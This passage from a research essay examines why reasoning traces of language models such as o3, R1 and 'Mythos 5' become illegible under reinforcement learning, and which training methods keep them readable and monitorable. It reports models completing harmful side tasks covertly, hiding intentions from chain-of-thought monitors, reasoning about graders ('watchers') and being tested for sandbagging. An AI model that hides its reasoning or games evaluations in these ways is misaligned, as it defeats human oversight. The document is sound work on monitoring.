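Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5's traces include the steps they should. The test, from the open-source collection by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, uses mathematics and physics questions with only a few known routes to the answer. A model that answers correctly has presumably used one of those routes, so another language model reads the trace and judges whether the route appears in it.

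Anthropic ran each question five times at each of several effort levels and counted only correct answers. Mythos 5 stated a known route about as often as the other Claude models compared, so on these questions its denser style did not make it leave out the main idea more often.

This is compatible with the card puzzle. The test questions came from the AIME and a set of graduate-level science problems, which usually need much shorter reasoning than a long game of solitaire. The judge also only has to recognise a theorem or method, which a language model can do even when the sentence is terse enough to slow a person down. The test measures something closer to what Emmons and colleagues call coverage than to legibility.

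The UK AI Security Institute, which had full access to the traces of a pre-release version of Mythos 5, was more worried. It concluded that the model would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Mythos 5 could often complete both its main task and a harmful side task without any written reasoning. It also followed instructions about what its trace could contain, such as avoiding certain words, 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8.

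Neither of those problems involves garbled text. Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than its recent Opus models, but rated it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. In one of Anthropic's own tests of covert side tasks, Mythos 5 was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning, despite its less readable style.

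### The models that followed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, reports that the model scored better on legibility than Mythos 5, even though the company rated Mythos 5.1 its most capable model at the time. This suggests that legibility does not simply decline as reinforcement learning and capabilities increase.

The score comes from about 4,100 simulated investigations. In each one, a Claude model plays a user or sets up a scenario, and a judge model grades the behaviour of the model under test on several dozen scales. One scale is "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as un-human-like text that is difficult to follow. Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on this scale but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

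There are two reasons for caution. First, Anthropic lists very long tasks among the likely blind spots of these investigations, and Mythos 5's reasoning broke down in long attempts. Second, the judge was Mythos 5 itself. A model that writes dense notes may follow them more easily than a person would, so its grades could understate the problem for human readers. This would affect the comparison between models less if the judge was equally lenient towards all of them.

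The "unfaithful thinking" scale also needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic uses it for reasoning that would importantly surprise someone who had seen only the model's visible output. A trace that openly described a hidden plan would count as unfaithful on this scale, even if it reported exactly what produced the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that testers found that the new models communicated more clearly than the previous Fable and Mythos models. This is at best indirect evidence about their traces, because it concerns how the models communicate with people. It does suggest that the dense writing testers noticed in Mythos 5 was not a permanent feature of more capable models.

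Traces can become harder to monitor while staying legible, as Gemini 4 Argon's did, so the decline in monitorability that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra isn't evidence that its traces are unreadable.

### Models that stay readable

The counter-evidence is broad but mostly informal. Researchers who read many traces report that recent models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and several other developers write traces much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If these reports are right, o3 is an outlier, and how strange a model's traces are depends more on which company trained it than on how capable it is.

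Measurements are consistent with this. Several leading models of 2025 scored high on the 0-to-4 scales used by Emmons and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also scored close to the maximum before Anwar and colleagues began to shorten its traces, so not every reasoning model that OpenAI trained developed hard-to-read traces like o3's.

A 2025 comparison of 14 reasoning models by the researcher Arun Jose gave a different result. Most of the models, including R1 and the Qwen model QwQ, produced illegible passages in their traces but readable final answers. Claude models were the exception. Traces were less legible on harder questions, which fits the later pattern in Mythos 5.

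Other researchers said this did not match their own experience of R1 and QwQ. They suspected that the companies hosting the open models had caused the problem, since the wrong sampling settings or lower numerical precision can make a good model produce nonsense. Jose replied with further checks and argued that hosting did not explain all of the result. Researchers still disagree about how much of it reflects the models themselves. Anyone can settle the question for an open model by running it with the developer's recommended settings, which is impossible for o3.

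Readable traces have the same weakness as evidence that unreadable ones do. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on clear examples and rewarded V3.2 for keeping to one language, and Claude models inherited a style that Anthropic had once rewarded directly. Few other companies have described what they do to the text of their traces, so a clear trace from one of their models might mean that outcome-only training is harmless or that the company corrected the damage without saying so. DeepSeek left the text of R1-Zero's traces alone and said so, which is unusual, and those traces were among the less readable ones.

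## Is relaxed selection the cause, and how could one tell?

Nobody has yet shown that relaxed selection makes some traces hard to read. The vocabulary that o3 picked up during training is consistent with the idea, but it comes from a single run. The differences between companies' models are probably due largely to the text each model learned from before reinforcement learning began. Repeated training runs, which take little compute at small scale, could separate these explanations.

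### A dispute about the default

In 2026, the question set off a long argument on the forum LessWrong. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who had worked on the study that counted o3's odd words, argues that outcome-based training shifts the meanings of words by default. When a company's models reason in clear, friendly English, Schoen suspects that some stage of training acted on the text of the traces. Schoen expects only this drift in meaning, not a new language or endless loops. The drift is harder to notice than either and could still mislead a monitor.

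The blogger nostalgebraist replied that o3 is the exception, since no other company's models write as strangely and some of them are more capable. On this view, the push for better answers has little effect on style at present. Traces can be plain or strange depending on details of the training set-up and on how the model wrote when reinforcement learning began. A model that starts out reasoning in clear prose may continue to do so.

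A third writer, 1a3orn, who examined DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations, attributes most odd text to the human notes that models learned from, which drop verbs, mix languages and contain mistyped Chinese characters. 1a3orn also thinks that midtraining largely sets the style of a trace, and that new terms such as "watchers" for a grader amount to very little of a new language. Schoen replied that nobody was predicting a new language, and that o3's terms had changed in meaning, not just become a little more formal.

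According to nostalgebraist, Schoen's view could also explain any model. An unreadable trace would support it, while a readable one would only suggest that the developer had intervened, even if no one knew of it. Schoen had cited R1's illegible traces as evidence. When nostalgebraist objected that R1 normally writes clearly, Schoen pointed to DeepSeek's fine-tuning on readable examples. Schoen saw no contradiction, because R1-Zero's traces had become illegible, DeepSeek had fixed most of the problem in R1, and some illegible text remained.

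That last claim rested on Arun Jose's comparison of reasoning models, which no longer supports it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's test of R1 with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace was seriously hard to read. The share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original traces had been least legible. The first host had evidently been running a damaged version of the model.

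Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results, though he thought the figures for Qwen models might be less affected. He also thought other evidence still supported Schoen's case.

nostalgebraist used Claude models, which first learn from their predecessors' traces, as the example of a good start. Their traces stayed about as readable after Anthropic stopped directly rewarding them. If large-scale reinforcement learning always garbled text that isn't directly rewarded, the traces should have become less readable.

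This argument weakened when it emerged that Anthropic had accidentally trained against some of the traces. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this affected around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second such incident. Schoen had already argued that training clearly shaped the text of Claude's traces. But nostalgebraist doubts that showing traces to a grader would do much to keep them readable if the grader had no instructions about them.

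Mythos 5 fits neither explanation well. Its traces also reached the training signal in a small fraction of episodes, and it could easily have inherited a readable style, yet its reasoning on the card puzzle became almost impossible to follow. Evidently, neither accidental exposure nor a readable starting style guarantees readable traces. Before Mythos 5 came out, nostalgebraist wrote that it would be surprising if a Claude model ever became as illegible as o3. Mythos 5's worst passages came close to that, though only in a few training environments.

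Schoen and nostalgebraist each complained that the other side had not said what evidence would count against its view, and the exchange ended without them agreeing on a test.

### What safety training did to o3

Schoen at first blamed o3's oddities entirely on capabilities training, the long stage of reinforcement learning that makes a model better at hard tasks. But the repetitive loops were far rarer in traces from before safety training, so Schoen now attributes the loops mostly to safety training.

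The method in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering, partly through fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Nobody has explained why this would produce loops, and the evidence that it does comes from comparing one model before and after the training. Schoen doesn't claim that such fine-tuning always harms legibility.

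The finding complicates Schoen's argument, as nostalgebraist pointed out. If training on traces made o3's traces harder to read, then such training isn't enough to explain why a developer's traces are readable. The kind of training pressure matters, and few developers describe the kind they use.

The shifted vocabulary is better evidence about outcome-based training because it came before the safety stage. In their post on metagaming for OpenAI, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's capabilities training. The words were rare at first, then became more common and more often meant something outside the scenario in the prompt, such as whoever was grading the model. The researchers found these words only through extensive manual reading, because "watchers" doesn't stand out the way "overshadow" does. Across five alignment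 tests, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

Selection may explain part of this slow growth, even though it looks like drift. Thinking about how a task is graded can help a model earn reward, so training could favour the habit. In one test, the model was told that a high score would block its deployment, and it reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on. There was no such increase when it was told that a *low* score would block deployment. Undirected drift wouldn't depend on the incentive. The habit also became more common in a test where traces stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

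However, the reward didn't require the model to call a grader "watchers". Selection may have made thinking about graders more common, while the word itself arose by chance. More recent OpenAI runs also show more reasoning about graders and oversight, as we would expect from selection. The post doesn't report whether the same words became common in those runs. If runs with no shared traces ended up with different words, chance would be the better explanation for the vocabulary.

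Even this milder drift can obscure a model's motives. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen describes o3's early traces as so non-linear and so dependent on the model's own vocabulary that they fit many mutually exclusive explanations of why it acted.

### Models that learn from their predecessors

Biologists give more weight to a loss that occurs in several independent lineages, but language models are often not independent. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces, which would explain why some of the same odd words appear in both. In that case, o3 and its successors count as one example of strange language. 1a3orn counted only two independent examples, OpenAI's models and Jose's study. The rerun removed most of the second example, and Mythos 5 has since provided a new one.

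One objection is that OpenAI could have filtered out strange traces before training on them. But if almost every o3 trace contained something odd, there may have been no clean set. Filtering can also fail. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments suggesting that goals and values can pass from one model to another through traces, even after filtering meant to block some of those goals and values. A conspicuous word should be much easier to remove, though a familiar word with a new meaning might get through. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B doesn't use o3's vocabulary, so either OpenAI filtered its training data or the model learned from something else.

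Inheritance and relaxed selection can both contribute to a model's style. A word could arise by drift in one model and spread to later models by imitation. But because models can inherit style, a finished model's style is poor evidence about what its own reinforcement learning did.

### What each explanation predicts

Biologists separate drift, selection and side effects using signs that have close counterparts in training, where researchers can repeat a run as many times as their budget allows. Under the covariance rule, drift grows roughly in proportion to η × √(T ÷ n) and the effect of selection in proportion to η × T, where η is the step size, T the number of steps and n the number of traces in each batch. If the differences between repeated runs come from chance, cutting the batch from 1,024 traces to 64 should therefore make them four times as large. The average effect of selection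 should stay the same.

Raising the learning rate is a less useful test because it speeds up both selection and drift. It helps only if the run is shortened to match. Doubling the step size and halving the number of steps leaves the effect of selection unchanged but increases drift by about 41%.

Since chance alone doesn't favour garbled text, a general decline also needs a source of damage, such as small random changes to the weights that spoil the trace but not the answer. Relaxed selection then predicts that readability will fall slowly in most runs, with different words and constructions degrading in each. A readability score can't be used to check for these differences, because five runs could all drop from 3.8 to 3.2 whether or not the same words and constructions had degraded.

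| Explanation | Repeated runs | Pace | Test of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed selection | Different words change in each | Slow, with wider differences between runs when batches are small | Plain wording works equally well |
| Selection against cost | The same words disappear in each | Faster with a stronger length penalty | Restoring the words doesn't improve accuracy |
| Hitchhiking | Useless phrases spread, often different ones | Fastest while the phrases accompany success | Deleting the phrases does no harm |
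| Inheritance | Runs with the same starting model look alike | Little change during training | The style is already in the starting model or its data |

Slow onset alone is weak evidence of relaxed selection, because a shorthand that helps the model but starts out rare will also spread slowly at first. Similar results across runs are ambiguous too. Runs that share a starting model could look alike because selection favored the same changes or because they inherited the same tendencies from that model. Telling these apart requires runs from more than one starting model.

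### How the evidence fits

Michael Sullivan and Koller have come closest to testing whether repeated runs diverge. They trained small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on grade-school math problems. For each model, they ran outcome-only reinforcement five times and supervised fine-tuning five times, with a different random seed each time. To measure legibility, they gave other models the opening of a trace without the question and had them guess which answer the trained model would give.

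The table compares the two kinds of training. A negative number means that traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

| Model | Read by three outside models | Read by models from the other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller found a similar pattern when they compared versions with about the same accuracy. They conclude that the Llama and Gemma runs each drifted in their own direction, as relaxed selection predicts.

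The numbers don't quite establish that. A trace that skips steps is hard for any reader to follow, including a model from a sister run, even if all five runs learned to skip the same steps. The study also compares the trained models with models that had just learned to imitate clear worked solutions, not with the same models before training. Llama and Gemma could solve very few of these problems at the start, so they may never have had a readable method to lose. The study does show that outcome-only reinforcement can produce less legible traces than fine-tuning, even without a length penalty.

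Qwen's results support the inheritance explanation. The untrained model could already solve many of the problems, but after answering it kept generating new questions. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. It could therefore improve largely without a new way of reasoning, and its traces stayed readable.

Inheritance can't explain everything, though. The meanings of o3's words changed within one stage of training, and the language consistency of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model declined even though it had started from example traces. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) found a related change in a model that reasons about a picture and then draws a box around an object. The model first learned from supervised traces, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the box. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the share of test cases with a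 correct box but the wrong type of object rose from 4.01% to 4.98%. Of the 10,000 cases, 229 had this mismatch only after reinforcement learning and 132 only before, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The mismatch is a failure of consistency rather than readability, but it became more common even though the model had started from supervised traces.

Little evidence suggests that selection for brevity causes strange language. Length penalties do shorten traces, but the shortened text has mostly stayed in ordinary language, and DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations don't save tokens. R1-Zero mixed languages without any reward for brevity. Selection for brevity explains missing steps better than it explains odd words.

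The evidence for hitchhiking is suggestive. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that traces will often contain many useless tokens by default, although its author had expected training to make every token count. Schoen cites Meta's report on its open-weight coding model CWM, in which gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became rarer early in training. It could increase later when some successful attempts happened to contain it, especially in long software tasks. The early decline suggests that selection was keeping the text readable. The later increase is consistent with hitchhiking, but also with the gibberish having become useful.

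In o3's published traces from a test for sandbagging, "marinade" appears 114 times, 100 of them in the same four-word phrase. A word that had acquired a useful private meaning should appear in more varied sentences. But these traces come from the final model, so safety training may be responsible for the repetition. Nobody outside OpenAI can delete the phrase and see whether the answers change.

Jose has suggested that odd words might help a little without meaning anything, because each one gives the model another pass of computation. Deleting such words would then hurt the model's performance a little, even though they aren't a code.

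On this evidence, inheritance and the training set-up explain much of the difference between companies. The changes in o3's vocabulary remain the best candidate for an example of relaxed selection in a leading model, but there is no second run from the same starting point to compare them with.

### An experiment that could separate them

Each of Sullivan and Koller's training runs used a single GPU, so an academic group could afford dozens of small runs. The experiment would start with two versions of one base model, both fine-tuned on the same worked solutions, written in full sentences for one version and in terse notes for the other. The tasks should include some that need written steps and some that don't. The researchers could check which tasks need them by also training the model to answer immediately, as Yu and colleagues did.

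In the baseline arm, the reward would depend only on the answer, with no KL penalty, no length penalty and batches of 1,024 traces. Other arms would each change one thing:

- batches of 64 traces, with the same number of steps
- a weak or a strong length penalty
- a reward decided by a coin flip
- the terse starting version in place of the plain one

With the coin flip, no way of writing can have a real advantage, so any change that recurs across those runs must come from the algorithm itself or from accumulated damage. The answers will also get worse, much as the mice lost fitness when selection relaxed on the whole animal, so this arm is most informative early on.

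If runs differ mainly because of chance in the batches, eight runs per arm should be enough to detect a fourfold difference in spread about 95% of the time. Other sources of variation, such as the order of the problems, would make the difference harder to detect.

Readability needs several measures. Human readers should grade a sample of traces, since Jose reports that an automated grader sometimes marked reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow. They should compare traces at the same positions, because longer traces can look worse without any change in style. They also need to check traces from several points in training for words whose meanings have shifted, which automated scores can miss.

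*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures how far training moves each token's frequency from that of a frozen partner model, and how well the partner can predict the next token in a trace. Researchers could use the same method to find out whether runs changed in the same way, with the starting model as the frozen partner. The shifts from two runs would have a correlation near 1 if the same tokens had changed in the same way, and near 0 if the changes were unrelated. Researchers could also use Sullivan and Koller's guessing test, but have each model read its own traces as well as those from other runs. A private code would be clear to the model that wrote it and obscure to models from other runs, while a vague trace would be obscure to all of them.

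During training, the researchers should record how often each odd phrase appears in right and wrong attempts. For the deletion test, they would remove odd phrases from some traces and equal amounts of ordinary text from others, then let the model finish. Without the ordinary-text deletions for comparison, a drop in accuracy might only mean the model isn't used to text with gaps.

| Explanation | Result that would refute it |
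|---|---|
| Relaxed selection | The same words change in every run, and small batches don't widen the differences |
| Selection against cost | The same changes appear just as fast with no length penalty |
| Hitchhiking | The phrases were no more common in right attempts while they spread, or deleting them hurts more than deleting ordinary text |
| Inheritance | The plain and terse versions end up with the same style |

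More than one explanation could be right, since they can apply to different features of the same trace, but the results would still be evidence in the dispute. If Schoen is right, word meanings will shift in nearly every baseline run, even from the plain start. If they don't, such shifts aren't the default, at least at this scale. If they shift just as much from every start and in every set-up, nostalgebraist's emphasis on starting points and training details would be hard to defend.

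A null result in small models would be weaker evidence about the largest ones. Sullivan and Koller observed nothing as illegible as the worst traces from leading models, and small models can't attempt tasks that take tens of thousands of tokens. To test the largest models, a developer would have to save traces at regular intervals during a large training run and publish them with a list of every stage that acted on the text. A few traces from before o3's safety training were enough to change Schoen's mind about where the loops came from.

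## Which training pressures would keep traces readable and faithful?

Developers can try to keep traces readable without first knowing why some become hard to read. They can keep a model close to text that is already readable, reward the wording of its traces, reward traces that the answer depends on, make success depend on a reader, or choose tasks that the model can't solve without writing. These pressures preserve different things. A penalty on foreign words won't make a trace faithful, and a trace that fully determines the answer may still be written in a code that people can't read. Most of the evidence comes from small models.

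### Staying close to readable text

The KL penalty discourages any change in wording, whether or not it affects readability. How well it preserves readable text depends on its weight, β. Suppose one trace in 1,000 starts out garbled and garbling brings a reward advantage of c. Under the equilibrium formula given earlier, keeping the garbled share below one in 100 requires a β of at least c ÷ 2.3, which is about 0.04 when c is 0.1 and 0.17 when c is 0.4.

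The higher weight would also hold back useful discoveries. Suppose the starting model uses a new method in one attempt in 1,000, and this method always succeeds while the others always fail. Training with a β of 0.04 would lead the model to use the method in almost every attempt, but with a β of 0.17 its use would level off at about a quarter of attempts.

Many developers therefore use a very small penalty or none. *LANG* (2026), a paper on multilingual reasoning, sets the weight to zero and calls this common practice. A small penalty may not be enough to keep the text readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding right answers and applying a small KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Late in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible,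 although the answers were still right.

Developers can also make odd text rarer by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how readily a model picks unlikely words. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning because higher temperatures led to incoherent text. A word with odds of 1 to 1,000 against the main alternative at temperature 1 has odds of about 1 to 19,000 at 0.7. Useful new ideas also become rarer, and DeepSeek didn't report a separate test of how the temperature change affected readability.

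Training on example traces happens once, before reinforcement learning begins. Yu and colleagues tested it on eight tasks, including small sudokus, matrix rotation and Go problems, where outcome-only training had left causal importance and sufficiency close to zero. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write solutions as if teaching a student, fine-tuned the small model on these traces without the final answers, and then applied ordinary outcome-only reinforcement learning.

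| Example traces | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Without examples, sufficiency began at about 0.2 and causal importance at about 0.1, and both fell quickly. With examples, sufficiency kept rising during reinforcement learning, although the reward still did not depend on the trace. Accuracy was also higher with examples, reaching roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets, compared with a plateau of about 30% without any. On the matrix task, the model had previously written only a general plan, but it now wrote out the matrix after each operation.

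The covariance rule explains why the effect lasted. The examples introduced a way of working that led to more correct answers, so outcome-only reward maintained it. Where written steps don't improve accuracy, the effect of examples could fade, as language consistency did in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model.

Sixty-four examples per experiment is very little data, so this method probably needs the fewest resources of those here, but it requires a stronger model or a person who can already solve the task in readable steps. Yu and colleagues chose these tasks because the original traces were so poor, so examples may help less where a model already writes useful traces.

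### Rewarding the wording

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward acts directly on the words of a trace by adding the share of them in the target language to the rest of the reward. If the target is English, a trace loses 0.1 when a tenth of its words are Chinese. If a right answer adds 1, that much mixing still raises the expected reward when it increases the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. Training with this reward should therefore remove mixing that helps little or not at all, but leave mixing that helps a lot.

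The small loss in coding that DeepSeek reported fits this. The team accepted it because people prefer traces they can read.

The loss can be larger in other languages. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) added a similar reward to training on school mathematics in several languages. Consistency improved in most of them, but accuracy fell, especially in languages with little training data. Starting each response with a fixed phrase in the user's language worked better, bringing consistency to 100% in every language except Swahili with only a minor loss of performance and no extra training.

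On logic puzzles, there may be no loss. *Logic-RL* (2025) found that models reasoned significantly worse when their traces mixed languages. Harder puzzles might cause both the mixing and the mistakes, but if mixing itself causes mistakes, rewarding only answers already favours a single language.

A language reward can increase the use of a language only if the model already writes in it at least occasionally. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) confirms this for rewards that favour either English or the language of the prompt. When models met this condition, the rewards worked well on the languages used in training. Models rewarded for English used it in 90.7% of attempts, and models rewarded for using the prompt's language did so in 94.9%. But the second group had partly learned to use their training language rather than match the prompt. When prompted in a language they had not trained on, these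 models reasoned in it only 35.0% of the time and in their training language 51.0% of the time.

*LANG* is stricter and rewards a right answer only if the trace and answer are both in the language of the question, so greater accuracy can't make up for switching languages. But if every attempt at a problem breaks this rule, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A reward for wording might also push a model to hide its reasoning. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) consider this unlikely if the reward is "orthogonal", meaning that some text can satisfy it and still describe the computation behind the answer. Their example is a reward for writing in capital letters, which a model can earn while openly stating a plan to cheat. In their experiments on coding and tracking coin flips, monitorability stayed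 high under orthogonal rewards. A language reward should usually be orthogonal too.

It protects very little of what makes a trace readable, however, since even o3's "watchers" counts as a perfectly good English word.

### Rewarding traces that the answer depends on

Yu and colleagues also tried to improve traces without any examples, by adding one of their two measures to the reward:

reward = answer score + α × sufficiency

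reward = answer score + β × causal importance

Here β weights the bonus, not a KL penalty. To save computation, they estimated causal importance at only ten points in each trace. The best weight was 1.0 for both measures, so a sufficient trace added as much reward as a right answer, while causal importance could add at most about 0.69.

Final accuracy was about the same as with outcome-only reward, even though such large bonuses might have distracted the model from solving the problem. Three more runs that rewarded causal importance at a weight of 0.8 gave the same result, though accuracy rose more slowly at first. The team didn't repeat the sufficiency runs because the outside verifier was expensive. Rewarding either measure generally improved the other as well.

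A trace can score well on sufficiency by repeating the question, so Yu and colleagues graded the traces again after deleting every paraphrase of the question as well as the answer. Sufficiency still rose, so copying can't explain the whole gain. The new traces contained more concrete steps and calculations than those of models trained only on examples, but their wording was less varied. On tasks that the starting model almost never solved, the bonuses did not reliably improve accuracy, because they contain no information about how to solve the task.

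The two bonuses miss different failures. A trace written in a private code could score high on causal importance but should score low on sufficiency, because an outside verifier would struggle to read it. A clear explanation that the model did not use would score low on causal importance and high on sufficiency.

Anwar and colleagues developed a bonus that needs no outside verifier. It compares how well different traces for the same problem predict the answer:

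bonus = [ln P(answer after its own trace) − ln (average of P(answer after each trace in the group))] ÷ length of the answer

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other traces. The average of the four is 0.3, so the bonus is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the bonus is zero, because the answer doesn't depend on which trace the model wrote. The method ignores differences among the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrates on the worst ones.

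A model could also earn this bonus by inventing a code that links certain words to certain answers. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in the answers that follow a given trace, whereas an ordinary KL penalty limits which words the model writes. Their penalty is the most direct defence against semantic drift among the methods here, but nobody has tested it on a vocabulary like o3's.

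They first used it to repair GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of training with a length penalty. The repair training did not reward right answers, yet it maintained or improved accuracy on the mathematics and broad knowledge tests.

| Test | Lost readability and completeness recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Broad academic knowledge | 42.4% | 82.2% |
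| Competition mathematics | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The recovery was smallest in mathematics, where long calculations need written steps most. Much of the improvement may have come from writing a little more, since simply rewarding longer traces worked about as well in this experiment.

Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful requests, then used another model to predict from part of a trace whether the response would be safe. Balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe responses equally, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% while the traces became about a tenth shorter, so length can't explain the gain. Rewarding length lowered balanced accuracy to 58.6%. The trained model also gave fewer unsafe responses, so its behaviour had changed as well as its traces. The team did not test whether the gains survive further training for answer accuracy. If not, a developer would have to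 continue the original training alongside it or repeat that training afterwards.

None of these bonuses would reliably catch the biased loan decisions described earlier, because those traces read clearly and largely determined the decision but gave the wrong reasons. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem directly in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in an added influence, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to fail, and trained models to explain how they used the influence or why they rejected it.

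One version fine-tuned the model on responses it had written with extra guidance, another used reinforcement learning with a judge, and a third gave guidance on the model's own attempts during training. All three generally made the influence easier to detect from the trace, across several models and monitors.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because a model might have given the suggested answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 60% of the time with the suggestion and 30% without it. The suggestion might then have caused only half of the matching answers. If the monitor flags 60% of all the matching answers, it might be catching every one that the suggestion caused, or as few as 20% of them. Fu and colleagues report scores based on both limits, and sometimes only one of the two improves with training. For one small Qwen model and one type of logic puzzle, the score based on the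 upper limit rose by 12.45 points while the one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22.

### Making a reader matter

Kirchner and colleagues used a prover–verifier game to make success depend on a reader. The prover, a large model, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and the verifier, a much smaller model, judges whether each solution is correct.

In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers. They then train the prover, which plays one of two roles depending on its prompt. The "helpful" prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and the "sneaky" prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its incorrect ones. The sneaky role gives the next verifier difficult mistakes to learn from, so that the helpful prover can't succeed just by sounding confident.

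Kirchner and colleagues tested legibility by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only right answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. This is rare before-and-after evidence from human readers that legibility declined. The solutions also grew longer, which alone would make them harder to check in 45 seconds, but the team describes the later ones as largely unintelligible too.

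After training with the prover-verifier game, the final helpful prover wrote solutions that people could check about as well as the starting model's. It solved many more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only on right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60% and that of the model trained only on right answers at 80%.

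This method comes closest to the pressure that keeps speakers of a human language intelligible to one another. Languages change constantly, but a change is only useful if other people understand it. A customer can't use a new word for bread to buy a loaf until the baker learns it too. People also have to talk to strangers, who don't share the private words of their family or workplace. Listeners therefore limit drift without a fixed standard of correct speech, and speakers and listeners can still adopt useful new words.

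In a prover–verifier game, a model has to write reasoning that a separate verifier can check, much as a wild munia's song may have to identify the singer's species to other birds. Rewarding only answers puts no such pressure on the text. Nor does a KL penalty, which compares the text with an older model's output, or a language reward, which counts words.

A verifier that always trained with the same prover might learn its private habits, as couples learn each other's. Kirchner and colleagues restarted both models from their original weights in each round and used solutions from several earlier provers, which should make such habits harder to learn. The human test also suggests that the solutions hadn't become a code between the two models. Several unrelated verifiers would be more like strangers, who don't share such habits, but the team did not try using them.

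The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable and the solutions were poor when it used only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy but poor legibility. A very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

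The game needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on relatively easy mathematics. The game also trains a model to write convincing wrong solutions, which could help test verifiers but be dangerous elsewhere.

Separating solving from explaining, as Kirchner and colleagues suggested, can avoid the loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee trained a solver only for right answers, then trained a second model to translate its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained in their version of the original game got only 22.3%, though that figure may overstate the loss because the model couldn't reason before writing its proof.

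Kim and Lee call the translator faithful because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. This is weaker than faithfulness as used here, since the translator could write a tidy proof of an answer the solver reached another way. The solver's own trace is also still under no pressure to be readable. Separating the two models therefore preserves a checkable argument for the answer, but not necessarily evidence of how the solver reached it. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

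Another possible reader is a weaker model that has to finish the problem from part of a trace, as in the tests by Roytburg and colleagues. Existing reward models can't replace this reader, because their scores barely correlated with how much a trace helped the weaker model.

### Choosing tasks that need written steps

If a model can't solve a task without written steps, rewarding right answers is enough to maintain those steps. Developers can identify such tasks as Yu and colleagues did, by comparing a version of a model trained to reason with one trained to answer immediately. They would need to repeat the comparison as models learn to do more without written steps.

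The mix of tasks also affects whether training preserves written steps. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a length penalty subtracts 0.1 for every long trace. Suppose also that written steps raise the success rate by 50 percentage points on tasks that need them and make no difference on the rest. If the model wrote the same way on every task, the steps would increase its average reward once more than one task in five needed them. But a model can learn to recognise easy tasks, and it would then drop the steps on those and keep them on hard ones. Sharing weights across tasks might slow this separation without preventing it.

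Useful tasks are those that the model sometimes solves, but can't solve without writing out its reasoning. If the tasks are too hard, successes are rare and give the algorithm little to learn from. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that allowing longer responses during training could reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improved performance.

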